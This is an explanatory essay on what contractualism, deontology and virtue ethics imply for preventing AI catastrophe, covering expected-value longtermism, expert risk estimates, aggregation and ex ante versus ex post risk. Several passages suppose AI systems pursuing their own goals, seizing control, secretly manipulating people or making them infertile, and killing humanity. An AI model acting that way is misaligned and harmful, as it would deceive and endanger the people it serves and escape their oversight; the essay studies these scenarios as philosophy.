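# What contractualism, deontology and virtue ethics say about preventing AI catastrophe

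## What does the usual case for preventing AI catastrophe assume, and who rejects it?

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that kills most or all living people, or permanently takes control of the future from them. Writers on the subject usually worry that AI systems far more capable than people might pursue their own goals and push humanity aside, or that the first government to get such systems might use them to make its rule permanent. The best-known argument for making prevention a priority rests on multiplying a small chance of success by a very large number of people. Contractualism, deontology and virtue ethics are families of moral theory that limit or reject this kind of reasoning.

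### The expected-value case

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) applied this method to AI in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1% or more, a figure they regard as highly conservative. They also estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, though they conceded that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates. On these figures, the spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000.

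If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill all of them, then spending $1 billion on AI to cut the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for doing good in the near term is the insecticide-treated bednet, which protects sleepers from malaria and saves a life for about $4,000. The same $1 billion spent on nets would save 250,000 lives, about three times as many. But this ranking depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 10% and everything else stays the same, the spending on AI saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each, which is 32 times as many as nets would save.

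Counting future people changes the result far more. Suppose humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, with 10 billion people born each century. That makes 100 trillion future lives, the lowest of the three totals that Greaves and MacAskill consider. (The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gets the same total from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.) Even with the chance of catastrophe back at 0.1%, $1 billion then saves a billion lives in expectation, or one life per dollar. On their main estimate, which allows for settling space and for conscious digital beings, every $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. Calculations like this one are the main support for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things we can do now, or the most important.

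These totals involve two kinds of adding. The first is across possible outcomes, which here are a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that the $1 billion makes no difference to whether humanity survives and a one in 100,000 chance that it saves everybody. The second, which philosophers call aggregation, adds up the benefits or harms of different people, so that many small ones can outweigh a few large ones. Each of the 8 billion people receives only a one in 100,000 reduction in the risk of being killed, and the figure of 80,000 lives comes from adding those reductions together.

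One can dispute the conclusion without rejecting either kind of adding. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad supposes that each century of human life has value *v* and that humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth, because a later disaster will probably end humanity even if it survives this century. Surviving the present century is worth *v*/*r*, this century included. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fr* to the chance of surviving it, so the action is worth *fv*, which cannot exceed the value of one century. If there are 10 billion lives a century and the risk is 20%, Greaves and MacAskill's absolute cut of one in 100,000 saves 500,000 lives in expectation for $1 billion. That is twice what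 the nets achieve, but far less than a trillion lives per $100. The usual reply is that risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is weak.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

The probability of catastrophe matters to every version of the case, and informed people disagree widely about it. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers on how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in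 September 2026. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

Other surveys cover different events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts for a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. This threshold is lower than extinction, but a loss of control without deaths would not count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a much lower threshold than that. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts its own version of the question.

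| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | The same | By 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
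| Svenska Dagbladet poll, via Omni | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | By 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, if business goes on as usual |

People who work on AI often give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI,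 which assumes that no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10% within a decade not unreasonable and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Such estimates vary partly because of how people construct them. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive: the science stalls, governments ban the dangerous research, powerful systems have goals compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. Disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it failed, the probability of disaster is about 6%, and if each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%. There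 is no record of past cases to settle which figure is right. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by Hanania, notes that the middle half of researchers' answers in the latest AI Impacts survey ran from 1% to 25%. The later sections therefore use stipulated probabilities and examine how a theory's verdict shifts as the probability changes.

### Why many philosophers refuse to add

The standard case against aggregation comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in a passage that Bertram (2006) reproduces in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm and mashed his hand, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by shutting off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match with an hour left and a huge audience. His injury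 will not get worse if they wait. Most people who consider the case think the rescuers should act at once, though Bertram, with football fans in mind, is doubtful. But if the viewers' disappointments add up, some number of viewers would be enough to justify leaving Jones where he is. Scanlon concludes that it is a mistake to add them up at all.

John Rawls had earlier called the underlying complaint the separateness of persons. A patient who endures an hour of dentistry to avoid a month of toothache chooses sensibly, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Jones suffers for an hour and gets nothing in return. A theory that adds up everyone's pleasures and pains treats them as if they all belonged to one person.

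Scanlon turned the thought into a rule, the individualist restriction, which counts only the objections of single persons and not the combined objection of a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the test compares people one at a time. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative puts a heavier burden on somebody else, I cannot reasonably reject it. Jones's objection to an hour of agony is stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football, so his remains the strongest however many viewers there are.

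The restriction has awkward consequences. Suppose five swimmers are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. Each swimmer has the same objection to drowning, so the restriction appears to recommend tossing a coin. Many contractualists reply that a coin toss would treat four of the five as though they were not there. They argue that the lone swimmer's claim balances only one of the five claims, so the lifeguard should save the five because of the four that remain. On this view, the number of people can break a tie between equal claims, but many small claims still cannot outweigh a large one.

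Derek Parfit raised a more damaging objection. He agreed that sparing one woman, whom he called Blue, 100 days of pain can matter more than sparing each of many others 10 days, but he thought this was because Blue would otherwise be so much worse off than they would. To show this, he changed the case so that everyone, including Blue, faces 100 days, and one can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone 10. The individualist restriction favours Blue however many others there are, which Parfit found plainly false. If he is right, one could explain the verdict about Jones by giving extra weight to the worst off, while still adding up benefits across people. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *moral categories and consequentialism* makes the related point that the Transmitter Room is no objection to consequentialism as such, because consequentialism judges acts by how good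 their results are, and a consequentialist may hold that the result in which Jones suffers is worse. Defenders of the restriction can accept the verdict Parfit rejected, on the ground that without the restriction contractualism would no longer be clearly distinct from utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the greatest total well-being. Scanlon himself has grown less certain of the whole approach. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says that his two contributions to the idea of justifiability to others, the first of which was to build a specific moral theory on it, "may well have been mistakes".

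AI catastrophe only partly resembles the Transmitter Room. A football viewer stands to lose very little, whereas a person killed by AI loses everything, which is more than even Jones loses. But the chance that any particular $1 billion prevents that loss is small. Philosophers who reject aggregation disagree about whether to judge people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or the losses of whoever ends up harmed (ex post), and this determines whether a tiny chance of escaping death counts as a small claim or a large one.

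### Three families of theory

Contractualism here means Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if no principle permitting it could be justified to each person affected. Scanlon considers what people could reasonably reject given what they know of their own lives, whereas Rawls imagined them choosing principles without knowing who they were. People can object only on their own behalf, but their objections need not be about well-being. A person can also object that a principle treats her with disrespect. Scanlon meant the theory to cover what people owe one another, which he accepted is only part of morality.

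Deontology is the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Its central notion is the constraint, a moral bar on doing such things to others, for example killing them. A doctor who has enough of a drug to save either one patient or five others may give it to the five, but may not withhold it from the one so that he dies and his organs can save the five. Five live and one dies in both cases, and deontologists think the difference lies in what the doctor does to the one. Some deontologists do count lives, but they deny that the count settles every case. Most also think that people have a duty to help strangers, with some choice over when, how and whom to help.

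Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character. On a common formulation, an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Such a person needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation and act well on it. The theory has no rule for or against adding up harms to different people. A wise official would notice that one policy endangers far more people than another, but she would not expect to decide by a single calculation. She would also ask whether a choice is just, honest, courageous or reckless.

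### Three questions that people run together

People who ask whether AI risk is a moral priority may want to know whether anyone may build AI that might kill everyone, how much everybody else must do to reduce the danger, or what taking part or standing by shows about a person's character. Someone who thinks we must always take the action with the highest expected value can answer the first two questions with one calculation, but contractualism, deontology and virtue ethics treat them separately.

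A deontologist might be strict about building AI but lenient about helping to make it safe, holding that no company may impose a 1% chance of death on 8 billion people who never agreed to it, but that a schoolteacher who gives her spare money to a local hospice and none to AI safety has done nothing wrong. Contractualism could be strict about both, since people in desperate need may have good grounds to reject a principle that lets others keep their luxuries. Questions about character are also separate from questions about what we may build and whether we must help. Scanlon, a contractualist, argues that whether a doctor may give a dying patient a fatal painkiller does not depend on the doctor's motive, although the motive does matter when we assess how the doctor deliberated. Similarly, an engineer might join an AI company for admirable reasons and still take part in something impermissible,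 or do permissible work out of vanity.

Rejecting aggregation also does not settle whether future people count or whether risk is acceptable, though people often think it does. Someone can add up benefits and harms across people and still leave out future people, as the calculation for the 8 billion did. And a contractualist can consider each future person's objections individually, provided that people who do not yet exist can have objections. As for risk, a theory that forbade every action with some chance of killing a stranger would forbid driving to work. Those who reject aggregation can permit driving because each person, considered individually, gains more from living where people may drive than she loses from the small extra danger.

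## Who is wronged if AI causes human extinction?

A contractualist can object to human extinction on behalf of the people alive at the time. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also object on behalf of the people who would have been born later, who account for most of the expected value in the longtermist case. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them.

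### Which objections count

Scanlon counts only the objections of individual people, and he also excludes impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle. A person has to object to what the principle would do to her, not merely to the world containing less art or happiness if people followed it.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this approach to four reasons why extinction might be wrong. Extinction would prevent a vast number of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain and early death, and cause them psychological trauma. She concluded that a contractualist can appeal only to the last two reasons.

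Finneron-Burns set out the argument earlier in her doctoral thesis, *What We Owe to Future People* (2015). The objection that extinction prevents births might mean that it wrongs the people who are never born. She answers that we don't owe justification to people who will never exist, just as a couple doesn't wrong the happy child they decide not to have. The objection might instead mean that the lost lives would have been valuable, even though their loss wrongs nobody. She replies that this value is impersonal, so it cannot justify rejecting a principle. For the same reason, she rejects the objection that extinction would end civilisation. She admits that she struggles to see its appeal, since nobody would be left to miss science or art.

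Pain and early death are clearly grounds for complaint. The psychological harm of expecting extinction is less obvious, but many people want descendants, and many projects make sense only if others will carry them on. A cancer researcher who learned that humanity would end in thirty years might see little point in continuing. A complaint requires only that some people would bear a serious burden, even if others would not react this way.

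### People who will exist and people who might

Finneron-Burns distinguishes actual people, who exist now or will exist at some time, from possible people, who exist only if we act in a certain way. If humanity survives, the people of 2150 will be actual, and she thinks we owe them the same justification we owe anyone alive today. But they will never exist if humanity dies out first.

The non-identity problem complicates the distinction. If your parents had conceived a month later, from a different egg and sperm, their child would have been somebody else. Large decisions change who meets whom and when people have children, and therefore who will exist. Suppose a government deploys an AI system that puts everyone under permanent surveillance. A few generations later, perhaps nobody living under it would have been born without it. If their lives are still worth living, the deployment doesn't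 seem to have made any of them worse off.

Finneron-Burns argues that contractualism avoids this problem. Contractualists assess principles from standpoints, which are sets of characteristics and interests that a person might have. Somebody will occupy the standpoint of a citizen under permanent surveillance, and that person can object to a principle that allowed the surveillance, whoever she turns out to be. After extinction, nobody occupies any standpoint. Oddly, this means that every later generation has a complaint if an AI catastrophe leaves humanity alive but captive, whereas only the people alive at the time have one if it kills everybody.

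### Three ways AI could end humanity

Finneron-Burns doesn't count an asteroid strike as wrong, because an asteroid is not an agent, although people could act wrongly by letting it hit. If AI systems aren't moral agents either, a contractualist will direct complaints about the extinction at the people who built the system or left it running.

Suppose that AI systems kill everyone within a week, using drones and engineered pathogens. Everyone alive could complain of pain, terror and early death, and it is hard to think of a competing complaint nearly as strong. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) also considers a system that kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Whether that would be bad may depend on whether death harms the person who dies, which followers of Epicurus deny. Finneron-Burns stipulates that premature death is a harm. If she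 is right, contractualists would condemn the painless killing too, because each victim has a complaint against it. A woman of 30 who would have lived to 80 loses fifty years even if she dies without warning.

A slow loss of control is harder to judge. AI systems might gradually take over work, government and companionship while people have fewer children each decade, until the last person dies of old age in 150 years. On Finneron-Burns's account, extinction would probably wrong nobody if everyone chose it freely and it infringed no one's rights, so whether anyone is wronged here depends on why births fell. If the systems manipulated people out of having children, or secretly made them infertile, those people could object even if they never found out. But a contractualist would have no ground for objecting if, as in a case Torres describes, a superintelligence used good arguments to persuade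 everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity then died out over 120 years.

In a real population decline, some people would probably be content to have no children while others would be desperate for humanity to continue. The second group could hardly demand that their neighbours become parents, because forced parenthood is a heavy burden. They would have a stronger complaint against a company or government that handed control to AI without their agreement. People born during the decline could also complain, since they will have existed.

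In the last case, conscious AI systems with lives at least as good as ours replace humanity. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, so he would say humanity had survived. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, argues that humanity would have ended, because people care that beings of their own kind carry on human achievements. She also discusses Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with much better lives than ours.

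A contractualist can judge the replacement of people by AI systems without deciding what counts as humanity. If people are killed so that the AI systems can have the resources, each of them has the same complaint as the victim of any other killing. Contractualism doesn't allow the successors' combined happiness to outweigh that complaint, and on Finneron-Burns's view the successors had no claim to be created. If everyone freely agrees to have no children and dies of old age, the replacement wrongs nobody.

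### Preserving humanity for its own sake

Many people will think something has gone badly wrong even if humanity dies out by choice. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, tries to explain why without appealing to the claims of the unborn. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and points to our capacities for language, moral thought, art and science. The right response to something with final value is to cherish and protect it, which does not require making as much of it as possible.

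Frick's reason to prevent extinction favours a longer human history without favouring a larger population, so it avoids an awkward implication of the argument from future happiness. If the reason were simply to have more happy people, it would make no difference whether trillions of them lived all at once, just before extinction, or were spread over a million years. Frick's reason also favours a future in which humanity flourishes over one in which it "grimly soldiers on", so it counts against permanent subjection to AI.

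Finneron-Burns replies that Frick needs to say what has the value. If it is individual humans, we could cherish the ones we have and create no more, and humanity would die out. If it is humanity as a whole, he still has to explain how to preserve it without creating more humans. Her own comparison with a forest suggests an answer. Trees die, so keeping a forest requires planting new ones, but not as many as will fit. In the same way, preserving humanity requires creating some new people, though it is unclear how many.

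The larger difficulty for a contractualist is that final value is impersonal. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) observe that Frick keeps contractualism's restriction to individuals' objections but undermines its restriction on appeals to impersonal values. A contractualist could still accept Frick's reason for preventing extinction as part of morality outside what people owe one another, but then voluntary extinction would be a failure to value something properly and would wrong nobody. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that it would wrong earlier generations who made sacrifices for posterity. Frick's reason also doesn't get stronger with the number of lives that extinction would prevent, so it cannot play the role that trillions of future lives play in the longtermist calculation.

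### Can possible people have a claim to exist?

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that contractualists don't have to exclude possible people. They rely on a distinction from Parfit's last paper between what is good for a person and what is better for her. Suppose that Ana will be born, and have a happy life, only if humanity survives. Extinction wouldn't be worse for her, because she would never exist, but humanity's survival would still be good for her. Finneron-Burns considers only burdens, and Ana bears none if she never exists. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people also have an interest in receiving benefits. On their account, the reason to reject extinction comes from Ana in the future where she exists and is glad to be alive.

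They support this with the case of a person whose life would be worse than never existing. Creating that person seems wrong for the person's own sake, so a harm can count even if it comes from being brought into existence. It is unclear why benefits should be different.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, answers this sort of argument, although her target is the philosopher Jeff McMahan. She proposes that a person's loss in some possible future counts against that future only if the person exists in it at some time. The miserable person's suffering counts because he exists in the future where he suffers, but Ana's loss doesn't because she never exists in the future where she misses out. Roberts grants that possible people matter for their own sake. She even grants that a happy life is better for someone than never existing, which Beard and Kaczmarek do not claim.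 She is a consequentialist, so her proposal doesn't depend on contractualism. She claims only that it is credible and that her opponents can't assume it is false.

Even if Ana has a claim, it is hard to say how strong it should be. Nearly everything we do prevents some possible person from being conceived, so if every such person had a full claim to exist, somebody would have a powerful objection to almost any principle. Finneron-Burns raises this problem, and Beard and Kaczmarek respond that claims to exist could have lower priority than the claims of people who exist anyway.

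But lowering the priority creates a problem when we compare people one at a time. At full strength, a possible child's claim to eighty good years would outweigh a couple's wish not to raise her, and they would have to have the child. If we weaken the claim until the couple may refuse, every other couple in the same position may refuse too, and it would be permissible for humanity to die out by choice. To avoid this, we would have to add together the claims of all the people who would never be born, which the individualist restriction rules out. Claims to exist could still matter where the living would give up very little by keeping humanity going. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that a contractualist may legitimately exclude possible people, but think that other positions are open to her.

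### Where the positions part

Torres separates the process of dying out from the state of the world afterwards, and classes Scanlon's contractualism among the views on which extinction is objectionable only because of the process. For total utilitarians, most of the loss is the future lives that extinction prevents. Both groups would condemn an AI massacre, so they disagree mainly about other cases.

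| View | AI kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children | The same, but happy, conscious AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actual people have complaints (Finneron-Burns) | Wrongs everyone alive | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs nobody |
| Possible people have claims too (Beard and Kaczmarek) | Wrongs the living and the unborn | May wrong the unborn, depending on how strong their claims are | The same |
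| Humanity has final value (Frick) | Also destroys something precious | Loses something precious | Depends on whether the AI counts as humanity |
| Total utilitarianism | Terrible, mostly because of the lost future | Also terrible, for the same reason | Could be an improvement |

Parfit thought that the difference between killing 99% and 100% of humanity was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only extinction would end humanity's future. A contractualist like Finneron-Burns would instead say that killing the last 1% wrongs another 80 million people, each as seriously as any earlier victim.

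Killing everyone would still be a grave wrong, because each of the 8 billion people now alive could reject a principle that allowed others to do it. Torres, who is sceptical that superintelligence will kill everyone, thinks that only the process of dying out matters and still supports measures to prevent such catastrophes. But the complaints of living people can't support as strong a case for prevention as the trillions of future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, and a contractualist who follows Scanlon may not even add up the benefits to the living. Counting future people fully might not strengthen the case much either, since the philosopher Emma Curran argues that each one's complaint would still be weak.

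## Can tiny cuts in everyone's risk outweigh large benefits to a few?

A contractualist has to decide how strong a complaint is when the harm may never happen. She can judge it ex ante, by how an act changes each person's prospects, or ex post, by the objections that the people harmed in each possible outcome could raise. The choice matters for AI safety research, which might save everyone but probably won't affect whether anyone lives or dies.

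### Prospects and outcomes

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, illustrated the difference with a vaccination campaign. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of three vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each of them with one permanently paralysed leg.
- The unreliable vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because it does nothing for her. One child's luck has no bearing on another's.
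- The selective vaccine saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 children with a particular genotype, and we know who they are.

If the only options were the paralysing and selective vaccines, we would know what would happen to each child. A contractualist would choose the paralysing vaccine, because each of the 1,000 children who would die under the selective vaccine has a stronger objection than anyone has to a paralysed leg.

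Contractualists disagree about the unreliable vaccine. It would leave about 1,000 children to die, and almost certainly at least one. An ex post contractualist would still choose the paralysing vaccine, because a child who died would have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. An ex ante contractualist would consider each child before anyone knows who will die. A 0.1% chance of death gives a child a complaint only 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death. That is weaker than her complaint against certain paralysis, so the ex ante contractualist would choose the unreliable vaccine.

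Frick defends the ex ante choice by considering one child alone. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 to a girl called Ann, a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8 for certain, and the unreliable one gives her 9.99 in expectation. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her the unreliable vaccine. The same is true of every other child, so we could tell all of them, including those who later die, that we did what was best for them individually given what we knew.

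The philosopher Caspar Hare uses similar reasoning against ex post theories. A doctor who vaccinated the children one by one, thinking only of the child in front of her, would choose the unreliable vaccine a million times. An ex post contractualist has to condemn the whole campaign even though each injection seems right. Scanlon originally took the ex post approach but has since changed his position, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credits Frick.

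This argument works because every child faces the same gamble. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that we cannot divide a case into identical gambles when people face different risks. A philanthropist who must choose between curing a few dying people and slightly lowering everyone else's risk cannot do what is best for each person, so he has to compare their claims.

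### Ten patients and 100 million citizens

Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) describes such a choice in a case called Catastrophic Risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and his donation would halve that risk.

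The research lowers each citizen's risk of death by five in ten million. Across 100 million citizens, that saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment saves. Someone who adds up benefits across people would therefore fund the research.

Curran thinks that most attempts to help people in the far future resemble Arthur's research, because we can't shape the distant future with much certainty. As concessions to longtermists, she assumes that future people have the same kinds of claims as living people, which sets the non-identity problem aside, and grants that helping them may produce the most good. But she denies that this means we ought to help them, or even that we may, when we could instead save people like the ten patients.

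She draws her reasons for doubting aggregation from a variant of Scanlon's Transmitter Room. A driverless train is about to run over an unconscious man, and it seems a bystander must stop it, however many passengers this makes late. Adding up the delays would ignore the separateness of persons, since nobody suffers all of them, and weighing them against the man's life would disrespect him.

Some philosophers respond by never adding complaints together. Others accept limited aggregation, which allows complaints to be added up only if each is strong enough relative to the strongest competing complaint. They might save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but they would save the one from death rather than any number of people from headaches. Supporters of either view can judge complaints ex ante or ex post, which gives four positions. Curran argues that all four require Arthur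 to treat the ten patients.

Someone who judges complaints ex ante and never adds them up would compare one patient with one citizen. The treatment reduces the patient's chance of dying from certainty to almost nothing, while the research reduces the citizen's by five in ten million, so the patient's complaint is about two million times as strong. If the citizen would lose fifty years by dying, the research gives her about 13 extra minutes of life in expectation. The result is the same whether there are 100 million citizens or 100 billion.

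Limited aggregation seems to offer the research a better chance. If a tiny risk of death is relevant to a near-certain death, Arthur may add up the citizens' complaints, and the total will outweigh those of the ten. To decide whether it is relevant, Curran draws on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who starts from the idea that people may give their own interests some extra weight. You may let a stranger die if saving her would kill you, but not if it would only give you a sore throat. If you couldn't justifiably put your own sore throat ahead of her life, you also can't justifiably claim help for it when that help would otherwise save her.

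Curran turns this idea into the Sacrifice Test. A complaint against one harm is relevant to a complaint against another only if you may refuse to suffer the first harm to spare someone else the second. She applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue, in which Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road, with nobody else around to help. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor, so there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him if he crosses. Most people would say he must cross anyway. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test against a likely death, so Arthur may not add up the citizens' risks, just as he may not add up headaches.

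Some people react differently when the case is more abstract, for example if Harry could save the child only by entering a lottery with a tiny chance of death. Curran isn't sure she shares this reaction, and she gives more weight to how people judge everyday risks. But even if she is right about Harry, it may seem strange to judge Arthur's case by Harry's, because Harry's choice affects two people and Arthur's research is supposed to save 50. Ex post theorists can take this worry seriously, because they consider how many people will actually die.

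### Why it matters that everyone would die together

Suppose that each citizen's risk from AI was independent of everyone else's, perhaps because it came from faults in medical devices. Without the research about 100 people would die, and with it about 50. Arthur couldn't know whom the research would save, but he could be practically certain that it would save more than ten people. Each of them would have as strong a complaint against dying as a patient would. An ex post theorist who accepts limited aggregation would therefore tell Arthur to fund the research.

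In the original case, however, the catastrophe kills either everybody or nobody. If Arthur funds the research, there is a 99.99995% chance that no citizen dies in a catastrophe and a 0.00005% chance that all 100 million do. There is no outcome in which 50 or 100 people die, so he can't treat the 50 expected lives as 50 people with complaints.

Curran argues that Arthur should instead consider 100 million possible complaints against death, and discount each by how unlikely the research is to make the difference. This leaves each complaint at five ten-millionths of its full strength, the same as on the ex ante view. The patients' complaints need almost no discount, because the treatment nearly always works. If Arthur compares complaints one at a time, the patients' complaints are again stronger.

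He also can't add up the discounted complaints, for the same reasons that the bystander can't add up the delays. With independent risks, he could tell the ten patients that he was letting them die because about 50 other people would otherwise die. In the original case, he has to admit that almost certainly nobody else would have died if he had treated them, because the chance that his research saves anyone is one in two million. He also doesn't expect anybody to suffer the harm that the added complaints represent. The discounted complaints fail the Sacrifice Test too, since I couldn't let someone die merely because saving her would make my own death in a catastrophe slightly more likely.

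| | Independent risks | One shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by the research | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that it saves anyone | Practically certain | 1 in 2 million |
| Ex ante, with or without limited aggregation | Treat the ten | Treat the ten |
| Ex post, one complaint at a time | Roughly equal complaints on each side | Treat the ten |
| Ex post, with limited aggregation | Fund the research | Treat the ten |

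Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, gives a simpler example. You can reduce the chance that a ship with 1,000 people aboard will sink by 0.001, or you can give 1,000 sick people a medicine that reduces each one's independent risk of death by 0.001. Either action saves one life in expectation, but the chance of saving at least one person is 0.001 for the ship and about 0.63 for the medicine. Moreno thinks that work on AI alignment is like reducing the ship's risk, because a misaligned superintelligence would affect all later generations at once.

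Ex post theorists have different ways of deciding whose complaints count, but these don't seem to help the case for the research. As Curran explains, Michael Otsuka focuses on the chance that someone or other will suffer a harm, and Bastian Steuwer suggests ranking people under each policy from the worst off to the best off. Suppose Arthur treats the patients and we rank the citizens this way. If the risks are independent, about 100 people killed by AI would almost certainly be at the bottom, and the research would have saved about half of them. But if the risk is of a shared catastrophe, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the ranking includes anyone killed by AI.

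Not everyone accepts that correlation should matter this much. Zameska discusses Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, a principle that some philosophers think ex post contractualists should follow. It would require Arthur to treat cases alike whenever the same number of people would die in expectation, so he could not favour the citizens threatened by faulty devices over those threatened by a catastrophe. Curran replies that an expected number of deaths matters only as a guide to what we really expect to happen, and so to what we can say to the people we don't help.

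Her reply makes sense from the patients' point of view but is harder to accept from a citizen's. A citizen is just as likely to die in either case, and the research reduces her risk by the same amount. It seems odd that she has a weaker claim to protection because her neighbours would die with her.

### Should we discount complaints first?

Curran discounts the citizens' complaints before asking whether they are relevant to the patients'. She credits Kacper Kowalczyk with pointing out that one could instead test for relevance first and discount afterwards. Death in an AI catastrophe is as bad for a citizen as death from disease is for a patient, so the citizens' undiscounted complaints are clearly relevant. Arthur could then add up 100 million complaints against death, discount the total by the small chance that the research works, and get the equivalent of 50 deaths, which would outweigh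 the patients' ten.

Curran answers with another case. A new flight path over a remote island would make many journeys much shorter but create a tiny risk that a falling plane kills the island's only inhabitant. Surely the airlines may use it. But a shorter journey is trivial compared with a death, so if we judged relevance before discounting, the passengers' claims would not count against the islander's, and we could never impose even a tiny risk of death for convenience. Otsuka originally proposed discounting ex post complaints because of cases like this.

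The flight path shows that we can't always judge relevance first, but a narrower rule is still possible. Perhaps complaints against the same harm are always relevant to one another, whatever the probabilities, and we should discount first only when the harms differ. This rule would allow the flight path and imply that Arthur should fund the research. But it fits badly with Risky Rescue, because it makes Harry's tiny risk relevant to the child's death even though he isn't permitted to refuse that risk.

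The narrower rule may also let trivial benefits outweigh a death. Enough shorter journeys would outweigh a tiny risk of death for one islander, and enough such risks would outweigh one patient's certain death. If we can combine these comparisons, enough shorter journeys would outweigh a death. Anyone who uses the rule to defend AI research has to explain why we can't combine them.

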